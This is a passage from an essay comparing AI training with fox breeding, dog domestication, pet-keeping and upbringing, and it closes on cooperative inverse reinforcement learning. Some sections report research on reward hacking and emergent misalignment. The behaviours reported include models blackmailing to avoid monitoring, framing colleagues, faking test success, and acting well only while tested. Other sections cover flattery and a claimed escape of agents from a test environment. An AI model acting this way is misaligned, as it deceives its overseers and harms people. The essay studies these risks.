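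The team bred only the tamest foxes, which in later years meant 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any change would come from breeding. Elite foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts the share at 18% for the tenth generation, 35% for the twentieth and 70% to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations.

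Part of the change was that fear starts later, at nine weeks or more in selected pups compared with about six weeks in unselected ones. This gives selected pups longer to get used to people before unfamiliar things begin to frighten them.

The foxes became friendly to people without becoming gentle in general. When the team tested pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. Belyaev graded the foxes only on how they behaved towards humans, so a fox that bullied its littermates could still get the highest grade.

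The experiment started with farm-bred foxes, though popular accounts often say it turned wild foxes into pets within about ten generations. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, trace the foxes' ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Experts at the time thought docile foxes had more young, and a photograph from 1922 shows a farmer holding one in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start a Soviet fur industry. Trut had written before the 2019 paper that the experiment's founding foxes were tamer than wild ones. She also co-authored *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024), a genetic study of 369 farm foxes that found only maternal lineages from North America, mostly from eastern Canada.

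Lord and colleagues also doubt that tameness caused the other changes. White patches appeared in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but Canadian breeders had selected for white patches decades earlier. Nobody has shown that the tamer foxes within the selected group are more likely to have them. In populations this small, chance could explain the difference. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls the criteria too restrictive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answer that the only trait domesticated animals share is tameness, which people already use to decide whether a species is domesticated.

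The change in behaviour still stands after this criticism, but it looks less surprising. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* cites the speed of the change as strong evidence that selection acted on genetic differences the founders already had. Belyaev concentrated a friendliness that farm foxes already had. His institute had much more trouble with wild-caught animals. Trut reports that only eight of 50 captured river otters contributed to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues say the researchers gave up on otters because so few bred in captivity.

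This also limits how much we can learn from the foxes about selective breeding as an analogy for AI training. The fox experiment showed that a breeder can greatly increase a measurable behaviour that some animals already show.

### Dogs, owners and oxytocin

Dogs have had far longer to adapt to people. *Food, Affection and Gaze* (Nandi, Aditya and colleagues, 2025) dates their domestication to between 15,000 and 40,000 years ago. It is uncertain why it happened or how much of it anyone intended. Dogs still bite more than 4.5 million times a year in the United States, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association. Some of this aggression serves the owner, since people have bred many dogs to guard houses and livestock.

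In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues proposed that dogs had gained access to the system that bonds human mothers to their babies. They measured the hormone oxytocin in the urine of dogs and owners before and after 30 minutes together. When a dog gazed at its owner for a long time, the hormone rose in both. It did not rise in hand-reared wolves or their owners. In a second experiment they sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses. Female dogs then gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' own oxytocin rose. They inferred a loop in which a dog's gaze makes its owner more affectionate, and the affection leads the dog to gaze more.

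Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, reanalysed the data and found that the owners' sex could also explain the result. Women's oxytocin rose whether they owned dogs or wolves, while men's stayed the same or fell slightly, and women made up 82% of the dog owners but only 55% of the wolf owners. The study also had only 11 wolves, so even if gaze mattered as much with wolves as with dogs, it had a 71% chance of missing the link. Kekecs and colleagues also compared dogs and wolves directly and found no significant difference.

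A later experiment cast doubt on the rise in oxytocin. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, tested 20 women and their dogs. In different sessions, each woman spent 15 minutes cuddling her own dog, a dog she knew only slightly or a furry toy. Oxytocin did not rise overall in the women or the dogs, and it made no difference who or what they cuddled. The researchers had chosen women as the group more likely to respond, so the owners' sex can't explain this result.

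Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017) later studied Japanese breeds, which are genetically closer to wolves than most dogs are. In *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, they found that oxytocin made these dogs gaze at their owners more too. But they had put two strangers in the room to make the situation more stressful, and Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018) ask whether the hormone reflects the pleasure of bonding or a way of coping with stress.

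Despite these doubts about the hormone and its history, people do get attached to their dogs. *Pet Face* reviews a brain-scanning study in which women looked at pictures of their own child and their own dog. Both pictures activated regions involved in emotion, reward and affiliation, but only the child's picture activated some other reward regions that matter in human relationships. Caring for a dog may therefore use some of the same brain regions as caring for a child.

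It is harder to say what the dog feels. Nandi and colleagues approached 150 street dogs in West Bengal and offered each dog chicken, a biscuit, stroking, eye contact or just their presence. The dogs stayed nearby longest for food, though stroking produced the friendliest behaviour. Like these dogs, about 80% of the world's dogs live without an owner's control. In India, people are the largest single cause of death among young street dogs, so a street dog has good reason to be wary of a stranger even when it wants the food.

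### How an animal gets its carer to act

Most owners judge an animal's needs by comparing what it is doing today with what it normally does. For example, they can notice that a cat in pain has stopped jumping on the sofa. Researchers can also test how much an animal wants something by making the animal work for it. Olsson and Keeling (2002), in *The Push-Door for Measuring Motivation in Hens*, found that hens would push through a weighted door to reach a perch at night. But what an animal wants is not always a good guide to its welfare, since a dog will eat enough chocolate to poison itself.

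Animals also influence what their owners notice. For *The Cry Embedded Within the Purr* (2009), Karen McComb and colleagues had owners record their cats purring at home, when the cats wanted food and when they didn't. The food purrs contained a high-pitched sound, like a cry or a miaow, on top of the usual low rumble. People found these purrs more urgent and less pleasant, even if they had never owned a cat. When the researchers removed only the high sound from the recordings, people found the purrs less urgent.

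The sound has a similar pitch to a baby's cry, which may be why it is hard to ignore. McComb suggested that cats learn to exaggerate it when they find that it works, and that this happens mostly where a cat lives with one person. If so, the cat and its owner train each other through the purr and the owner's response to it. A hungry cat can use the purr to communicate a real need, but a cat that someone else has already fed can use it too.

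Dogs may have evolved a trait with a similar effect. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Facial Muscle Anatomy in Dogs*, dissected six dogs and four wolves. All the dogs had a well-developed muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, which makes the eyes look larger and sadder. The wolves had at most a few fibres in its place. In a separate test, dogs raised their eyebrows at a stranger more often and more strongly than wolves did. An earlier study that Kaminski worked on found that shelter dogs that raised their eyebrows more often were adopted sooner.

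Kaminski attributes the muscle to people unknowingly favouring dogs with expressive eyebrows. The shelter result shows how that could happen, because a dog that somebody takes home is more likely to be fed and protected. But the anatomical sample was very small. Smith and colleagues (2024) also found well-developed muscles of the same kind in African wild dogs, which nobody has domesticated. The muscle could therefore have evolved for communication within a pack, and wolves may have later lost most of it.

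Those being cared for can evidently influence their carers, as babies do, but not control them. A cat can get its breakfast earlier, but its owner still decides whether it may go outside and whether it will ever have kittens. The cat's purr and the dog's eyebrows seem to work by triggering responses that people already had, probably because those responses helped their ancestors look after babies. A person who relied on an AI could similarly learn which complaints got the quickest help, but only if the AI responded to complaints.

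### Loving an animal and harming it

Many people find the flat faces, large eyes and round heads of pugs and French bulldogs endearing because they look like a baby's. Breeders shortened the skull without shrinking the soft tissue inside it to match, so many of these dogs struggle to breathe, especially in hot weather or when they run. McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of Companion Dog Breeds*, analysed records of more than 580,000 British dogs. Median lifespan was 11.2 years for flat-faced dogs, 12.8 for dogs with medium-length faces and 9.8 for French bulldogs. Part of the gap could have other causes, such as differences in who buys each breed, but breathing trouble is a well-documented result of the shape that buyers want.

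Many people who own these dogs love them and don't see the problem. Packer and colleagues (2012) asked owners of dogs with an obstructed airway whether their dog had a breathing problem, and 58% said it did not. The same owners often reported snoring and gasping, but they thought this was normal for the breed. Looking after the dog every day had not helped them see that it was ill, because they had grown used to the signs.

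Unlike warblers that give suitable food to a cuckoo chick instead of their own, these owners feel real affection for the right animal. Their affection still leads to harm, because many buyers choose the flat-faced puppies they find sweetest and breeders supply more of them. This demand keeps producing dogs that can't breathe properly, even if no individual owner wants this.

Neutering is a more difficult case. It prevents unwanted litters, many of which would end up in shelters or on the street, and protects females from womb infections and the dangers of giving birth. It also makes pets easier to live with, which mainly benefits the owner. But it can harm some dogs' health. Torres de la Riva and colleagues (2013) studied 759 golden retrievers and found hip dysplasia, a painful joint disorder, in 10% of males neutered before the age of one, twice the rate in intact males. The decision therefore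 depends on the animal's breed, sex and age, which a careful owner can discuss with a vet.

Neutering also clearly separates the two meanings of alignment. An owner who neuters a cat and keeps it comfortable until it is 18 has served its welfare well but ended its reproduction. Most owners feel no conflict about this, because they care about the cat and not about its descendants. We can't know whether the cat would agree, but cats have no concept of descendants and so can't miss having them. People understand what descendants are, and many want them, so a carer that looked after people in the same way would take away something that many of them want.

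### Twenty billion chickens

More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than any species of wild bird, and people kill over 70 billion a year for meat, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. If we measure reproductive success by population, as Cannell does for humans, domestication has served chickens better than almost anything else could have.

Breeders selected chickens for cheap meat and got it, but the individual bird has fared badly. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 line on the same feed. At eight weeks the modern birds weighed about 4.2 kilograms, more than four times as much as the older type. Their legs often can't support this weight properly. Knowles and colleagues (2008) assessed 51,000 birds on British farms at an average age of 40 days and found that 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3%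 could hardly walk.

Breeding could in principle have produced birds that wanted only what a farm provides, but it seems to change some traits much more easily than others. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that researchers selected red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, for reduced fear of people. The birds became calmer and more tolerant of one another, but they still wanted to perch and to bathe in dust. Farmed hens want to do both too, and many live where they can't do one or both. A calmer bird can still be miserable, and a farmer may be more likely to overlook its misery because it no longer panics when he walks past.

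Chickens show why the number of survivors is a poor measure of how well a stronger party treats a weaker one. An AI that kept ten billion people alive might be serving them or farming them for something it wanted. To tell which, we would need to know how those people lived and whether they could refuse.

### Whether an AI would keep people as pets

In 2015 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said he no longer feared intelligent machines because they would look after people as people look after the family pet. He added that he had started giving his own dog better food because he wanted to treat others as he hoped to be treated.

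People are far cleverer than cats and could easily do without them, yet they spend a great deal of money keeping them healthy. People fed working horses in return for labour, but most pet cats do no work. Pets are therefore better evidence than working animals that a stronger party will sometimes serve a weaker one because it wants to.

But the same people eat chickens, and most families who pay for a dog's operation have never wondered about the birds' leg joints. People are fond of only a few species, for reasons that have little to do with the animals' intelligence or capacity to suffer. Pigs, for example, are at least as clever as dogs. We would need some reason to think that an AI would treat people the way we treat dogs rather than the way we treat chickens. Women's brain responses to children and dogs overlap, which suggests that affection for pets may partly be parental care directed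 at another species. An AI that had never needed to raise young might have no such feeling to extend to people.

Pessimists also reply that owners change the animals they keep. People liked wolves enough to live with them, and over time bred them into dogs such as pugs. Belyaev's team stopped about 95% of the male foxes from breeding, and kept most of the elite foxes in cages. If an AI wanted human company the way people want a dog's, it might prefer people who were calmer, prettier or more grateful than we are, and it could produce them in a few generations, or faster if it could edit genes. The AI would then be very fond of the humans it had produced, who might be fond of it too.

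Asking people after an AI has remade them can't settle whether the change was good. An elite fox that whimpers for a handler's attention would presumably be glad to be that way. A parent who raises a child to approve of whatever he did could likewise cite the child's approval in his defence. We could instead ask people before anybody changes them, and most would surely object to an AI that bred out their wish to run their own lives.

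A defender of the pet analogy can say that not every owner behaves like this. Many people take in mongrels from shelters, and some governments have tried to undo the damage breeders did. Since 2019, for example, the Dutch authorities have enforced a rule against breeding dogs whose muzzle is less than a third as long as the skull. But the dogs depended on other humans noticing the harm, caring about it and having the power to stop the breeders. People kept by AI systems would likewise need some AIs to take their side against others.

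### Learning from animal handlers

A soldier holding an assault dog's leash still has to work with a mind he can't see into. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people who use AI in war or medicine are in a similar position and should learn from dog handlers. AI users can see what information goes into a system and what decision comes out, but often not why the system made it. Wood wants them to think of themselves as handlers rather than users.

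He believes that trust in an opaque partner depends more on familiarity than on explanation. A dog's owner may trust the dog more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist better understands why dogs behave as they do. Similarly, an experienced tank commander can sense that something is wrong with the vehicle before finding the fault.

To build this familiarity, handlers would join while the AI was still in training. They would see its mistakes and how the developers corrected them, and try to trick or break it themselves. In the field they would decide when to let it act, as a dog handler decides when to take off the muzzle, and they would be responsible for what it did. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood points out that you can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey you straight away, and he thinks the same is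 true of an AI. He complains that much of the debate about teaming people with machines starts from systems that are already trained.

He also divides trust into parts, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. We can trust someone to be capable, reliable, ethical or sincere, and having one of these qualities doesn't guarantee the others. An AI that finds and hits enemy vehicles every time is capable and reliable, but it isn't ethical if it ignores civilians nearby. Wood thinks a dog can be sincere with its handler but doubts that an AI could be. Without sincerity, a partnership with an AI would lack part of what makes the one between handler and dog work.

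Wood accepts that the comparison has other limits. Many machines running the same AI can all make the same mistake, whereas a frightened dog that bites someone acts alone. AI systems go wrong because of bad data or an enemy's interference rather than fear or frenzy, so a handler would have to learn different warning signs. People can also become too attached to robots. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot, although the robot was there to keep soldiers out of danger.

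Wood's advice to involve handlers early is sensible and would be worth following even if the comparison with dogs failed. His confidence in their gut feelings is harder to share. A handler can read a dog partly because both are mammals that tense up when afraid, and because the dog changes little from one day to the next. Developers can change an AI overnight with an update. Familiarity can also mislead, as it did the owners who heard their dogs gasping every day and saw no problem. Wood himself notes that owners are not always better at predicting what their pets will do, even if they can tell when something is "off".

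A dog that would panic at gunfire in service will probably panic on the training ground too, but Hinton fears that an AI could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Trying to break the system during training would then help less, and its handlers would also need to check its behaviour in real use, starting with jobs where a mistake does little harm and they can still stop it.

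## Whether AI training resembles selection, breeding or upbringing

Breeders shape an army dog by choosing its ancestors, and the dog then learns from its own experience. AI developers do something slightly different from both. The table compares gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's weights, with the three natural processes people most often liken it to.

| Process | What it adjusts | Information in each step | Who sets the conditions | Who sets the reward | Can the learner represent the target? |
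|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How common each gene is | Very little: who left offspring, once a generation | Nobody | Nobody; genes spread if their carriers out-reproduce others | No, except for humans, and only recently |
| Selective breeding | How common each gene is | Little: which animals the breeder chose, once a generation | Mostly the breeder | The breeder | Hardly; a dog has no idea what its breeder is aiming for |
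| Learning within a human life | Connections in one brain | A lot: surprises, pleasures and pains all day long | Parents, other people and chance | Mostly inborn brain circuits, which other people can trigger with praise or blame | Yes, if the target is what the parents want |
| Gradient descent | Weights in one network | A lot when predicting text, much less when a task earns a single score | Developers, though other people wrote most of the text | Developers, imperfectly | Often; a large language model can describe what its developers want |

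How closely gradient descent resembles selection, breeding or upbringing depends on the stage of training. A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text, and a single page gives it hundreds of corrections. In reinforcement learning, it may work through a long programming task and receive only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit of information. A breeder who picks one fox out of twenty supplies about 4.3 bits ($\log_2 20$). But developers can run a vast number of attempts, and gradient descent changes all the weights in whatever direction makes the successful attempts more likely, while a breeder has to wait for a useful gene to turn up. However, a pass usually strengthens everything the model did to get it, including any cheating.

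### The case for breeding

In January 2026 a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares argued that training an AI is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. Breeders decide where their animals live and which behaviour earns them a mate, much as developers choose the text a model reads, the tasks it attempts and the scores it gets. The wolves that became dogs succeeded by suiting life with people, so it would be odd to call dogs a failure because they don't try to have as many puppies as possible. On this view, an AI should likewise be judged by how well it does what its developers selected it to do, not by whether it pursues its reward signal everywhere. By that standard dogs are fairly reassuring, since most breeds rarely attack people unprompted.

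The critic thinks that gradient descent should do better than breeding because it can correct an unwanted habit directly, without waiting for a mutation, and can produce a system that has the relevant concepts. Nothing in a dog's genome represents the idea of a good companion, but a language model can write a sensible list of what people want from one. A model may understand such an idea without acting on it, but the critic argues that training can connect the two, because some models recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and gently steer them away from it. Models that fail at this usually agree with the user instead, which developers have also encouraged by rewarding answers that people enjoy.

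The critic also warns that a superintelligent dog might love human company and still decide that people are not very good owners. It could then replace them with beings that play with dogs more and care for them better, or alter people until they did. Humanity might not survive the change, even though the dog would have kept exactly the affections that breeders gave it. The critic answers that people breeding ever cleverer dogs would have time to improve the dogs' aims as well. That works only if intelligence rises slowly enough for the breeders to notice a problem, and if the dogs still let them control the breeding.

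The argument also overstates developers' control when it claims that they can reward whatever they like. They can choose the scoring rule, but they often don't know what it will reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of training tasks during one training run. Some tasks leaked their answers, for example by leaving the correct repair in a program's stored history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes finding such leaks in advance by having an AI agent look for loopholes, which developers kept closing until it found no more. Similarly, breeders of flat-faced dogs fully controlled which dogs mated but still got breathing problems that few of them wanted.

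### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope and the alignment researcher Alex Turner have argued since 2022 that the best comparison for AI training is one person learning over a lifetime. Genes build the brain circuits that make sugar or a smile rewarding, but they can't contain the idea of justice or the face of a particular friend. People come to care about such things through experience. If this comparison is right, billions of people are examples of a learner acquiring values, whereas human evolution happened only once. Turner also argues that a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it but doesn't necessarily become what the learner wants. For example, most people who know that heroin would feel wonderful don't want to try it.

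A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* lists some similarities between brains and neural networks. Large parts of both start out more or less random. Both learn from rewards and by predicting what comes next, and both take in a great deal of language, whereas natural selection does none of this.

These similarities make human learning a better guide than natural selection to how an AI's values might form, but they also give some cause for concern. A boy whose brain rewards him for eating sugar may grow up to value his health and refuse dessert. His values then differ from what his brain rewards, and we approve because we like the result. An AI that developers reward for helpful answers might also come to value something other than the reward, and the developers might not like what it values.

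Unlike a network, children are also born with brain circuits that make other people's company and approval rewarding, so parents don't have to create an interest in people from nothing. But the same brains can reward bullying, cheating and violence. The critic who favours the breeding comparison thinks developers could improve on nature by rewarding a model only for good conduct, and perhaps for better conduct than any human manages. That would combine the breeder's choice of reward with the brain's detailed way of learning, but it would still depend on developers recognising good conduct.

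### Domesticated machines and feral ones

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. Selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI models differ, new models inherit features from old ones, and companies keep the models that sell. He expects this competition to favour selfish, deceptive and power-seeking systems, much as natural selection has usually favoured selfish animals.

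The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has often produced meek, obedient animals. They think it matters more whether the selection is blind. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test today's AI systems are domesticated.

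Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on people continuing to decide which systems to copy and which to scrap. If AI systems started copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power, they would have gone feral, like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous. They also warn that a domesticated system may not be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

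Commercial pressure might lead companies to select selfish AI systems without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on it, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than an aeroplane and that engineers understand it less well. The comparison is also weaker for deception, because everyone can see when an aeroplane crashes, but customers may keep buying a deceptive AI because it deceives them, and the market would then reward deception instead of removing it.

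An AI might also work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a good defence of their claim about natural selection, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a system could acquire dangerous aims in other ways, most of which their paper doesn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside systems, which showed that AI can get past its developers' restrictions while people still decide which models to build.

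Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, expects AI to be unselfish and even submissive. Animals evolved drives for survival and dominance because they had to stay alive and compete for food and mates. A language model produces answers for other people, data-centre staff keep it powered, and its users and developers select it for usefulness. Heylighen regards reinforcement learning as a faster version of this selection, in which answers that please people survive and the others disappear. He therefore worries more about flattery than about rebellion, and cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people's paranoid or suicidal thinking.

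Heylighen's prediction of flattery is plausible for the same reason that breeders get affectionate dogs. He is less convincing when he says that people need not fear AI seeking control. In one of his own examples, an AI tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. This AI has no ambitions of its own, but it is still a threat to the boss. Heylighen hopes that better training will rule out such behaviour, and he points out that models absorb moral values from what people write. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". This is evidence that it has learned what people usually say, but its conduct may change when later training rewards something else.

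### What reward has done to trained models

Researchers can test this directly, often by studying reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task. They worry that a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task will start to misbehave elsewhere, which they call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) lists several kinds of training that have produced it, including training on bad medical advice and even on unpopular aesthetic tastes. Why such narrow training affects behavior so broadly "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

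Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would fail. The instructions mentioned ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then put them in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the company to give the model more influence. Another AI judged the results, and the researchers averaged ten scores, where higher meant worse behaviour.

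The five cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The original model's results work out at about 0.24, so the cheating spread to other misconduct, but only slightly in some runs. Much of the increase came from the blackmail test, which critics say has an unrealistic design. Without that test, the average rose only from 0.265 to 0.298.

A simple remedy called inoculation prompting worked well in this experiment. During training, the researchers told some models that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models still learned to cheat on the programming problems, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Similarly, a child can learn to bluff at poker without becoming a liar, because all the players accept bluffing as part of the game. The remedy has a counterpart in upbringing but not in breeding, because a breeder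 can't explain to a fox that biting is allowed only in a particular situation.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model then praised reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its scores across four runs were 0.37 to 0.55, all worse than those of the models trained without these documents. With the blackmail test excluded, cheating raised its average score from 0.298 to 0.432, four times the increase in the ordinary model.

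Their explanation is that the model had already learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and the new documents did not break that link and may have strengthened it. To check this, they trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model did not seem to make. After reward-hacking training, the model trained on these documents did judge actions more by their consequences. The researchers used only one model and one set of problems, so they can't say how general the result is. It is still a warning to anyone who hopes to raise an AI by explaining good values to it, because a model can express a belief convincingly without that belief determining what it learns next.

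Other groups have found less spread, or none. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute used four open models to try to reproduce a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which had found widespread misconduct in models that learned to cheat. They easily got models to cheat, but the overall rate of misconduct was only about 4% to 13% in the runs they listed for their two main methods. The results also depended heavily on chance. When they trained one small model twice, changing only the random starting point, it framed its colleague 65% of the time after one run and 39% after the other.

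In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov let two large open models discover cheats for themselves on a wide range of programming tasks. One often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that reported success on every test. Both models came to cheat often, but the training produced almost no misconduct on tests of blackmail, sabotage and similar behaviour. This was true even when instructions called cheating evil and the models cheated anyway. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a bad character, but can't rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have had a different result.

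Remedies are equally uneven. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit in the UK group's models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that an extra stage of training, given before a model learned to give risky advice, cut bad answers from 49% to 21% on the kind of advice in the training and from 41% to 17% on other subjects. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that after inoculation prompting and two other common remedies, models could pass standard tests but misbehave again when the prompt contained certain cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive the behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculating prompt produced.

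### Whether anyone still needs the analogies

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence about AI systems, even of poor quality, now outweighs any comparison with evolution. If most past wars have had fewer than a million casualties, that record is a reasonable basis for guessing the toll of the next war. It would be absurd to rely on the same record for a war already under way and ignore the reports from the front. The essay grants that broad analogies may have been reasonable evidence in 2005, when there were no comparable AI systems to study.

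It also objects that evolution and AI training make different things. Evolution shapes a genome, a set of instructions for growing a brain that will then learn for decades. No genome could reliably make every adult want one abstract goal regardless of their childhood, so it is unsurprising that ours doesn't. AI developers adjust the finished mind itself. They would face the same task as evolution if they could choose only a network's design and training settings and then had to leave it to learn from whatever it met. This difference considerably weakens human evolution as evidence that developers will fail.

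A commenter replies that the main argument never depended on evolution, because we can't predict how a network will behave in new conditions from a good score in training. Jose and Stastny's experiments support this. Every model that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end of training, but these models differed widely in how badly they behaved elsewhere.

For today's models, the essay is right that experiments are better evidence than analogies. The results depended on the model, the wording of the prompt and sometimes luck, which nobody could have worked out by studying foxes or contraception. A few weeks of bad rewards don't usually turn a decent person into a blackmailer, so upbringing, though the closest match in other ways, would have been misleading about how suddenly a model's conduct can change.

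The experiments are themselves a kind of analogy for systems that nobody has built. The models they used resemble future AI more closely than any animal does, but researchers could stop, retrain or delete all of them. Natural cases include some situations that these experiments left out, such as an animal that escapes from its breeder or a species that gains powers its ancestors never had, and can suggest what to test next. For example, researchers could let simple programs copy themselves in a sealed simulation, choose the survivors in only some runs, and compare how quickly selfish variants spread with and without that selection.

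The most useful analogy may also change as AI does. A model that learns from text and from scores its developers chose resembles a pupil in many ways and a farm animal in some. If AI systems ever copied themselves and competed without supervision, natural selection would act on them directly, and experiments in which people control how models are copied would be a poor guide to the result.

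## How a machine could serve people whose wants it does not know

A babysitter who can't tell why a child is upset might ask, or might put a snack and a blanket within reach and see which the child takes. A good babysitter will also interrupt her film to look after the child. AI researchers have a design that corresponds to each of these behaviours. One machine infers what a person wants, another gives the person more options without knowing which they will choose, and a third learns to put people's welfare ahead of its own reward.

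### Inferring what someone wants

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind the stunt helicopter, infers a person's goal from their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with using this method to serve people. If a robot's owner wants coffee in the morning and the robot adopts her goal, it will try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. An owner who makes coffee as efficiently as possible also teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it where she keeps the spare coffee.

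One approach is a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what she wants. The robot starts with probabilities for the different things she might want and revises them as it watches her. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the method is called cooperative because the person has a reason to act in ways that show the robot what she wants, since a robot that understands her is more helpful.

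Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She can make two items while a robot watches, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she thinks only about her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot can learn that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, robots served people better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that only did the task well.

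A carer can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask. Suppose a child is hungry with probability 0.6 and otherwise tired. The right help scores 10 points and the wrong help loses 5. Feeding the child straight away has an expected score of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 5 = 4$, and putting the child to bed has an expected score of $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 5 = 1$. If asking loses 1 point but always reveals the need, a carer who asks can always give the right help and score $10 - 1 = 9$.

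Asking is no longer worthwhile once the carer is sure enough. If $p$ is the probability that the child is hungry, feeding is worth $15p - 5$, which exceeds the value of asking, 9, when $p$ is above about 93%. A machine that is wrongly 95% sure the child is hungry will therefore feed it without asking, so the machine's uncertainty no longer protects the child.

The child's answer may also be unreliable. If it is right with probability $q$, whatever the child needs, a carer who asks and then does what the child says can expect

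$$10q - 5(1 - q) - 1 = 15q - 6.$$

If the answers are right 80% of the time, asking is worth 6, which is still better than feeding the child straight away. The two options are worth the same when the answers are right two-thirds of the time, and below that feeding the child straight away is better. A carer who believes the answers are always right, when they are right only 60% of the time, expects 9 from asking but gets 3, which is less than it would have got by not asking.

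A machine has to judge how far it can trust what people say and do as a guide to what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how competent their simulated robot assumed the person to be. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing from watching. One that assumed perfect behaviour also did badly, because many different preferences would lead a perfect person to take the same route. Robots did best when they assumed the person was fairly competent but made some mistakes.

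The method also works only if the person's real want is among the possibilities the machine considers. If a child has earache but the machine considers only hunger and tiredness, it will choose the wrong help however carefully it asks. The calculations are hard too. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) offers a more efficient way to solve such games, which it describes as previously intractable even for a person and a robot cooking a meal together.

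Serving people's wants can also conflict with their welfare. The girl who screams at her measles shot wants to go home, and a robot that served her wants would take her there. Developers could define the reward as her welfare, but her answers would then be weaker evidence of the reward, because she knows much less about measles than about whether she is hungry.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast robots with employees, who have desires of their own. They think a robot goes wrong only because it doesn't know what people want, since anyone who could specify the right reward could program it into the robot. Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree, because they think a trained system might know exactly what people want and still pursue something else. Better inference would then only help it predict people.

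### Widening what someone can do

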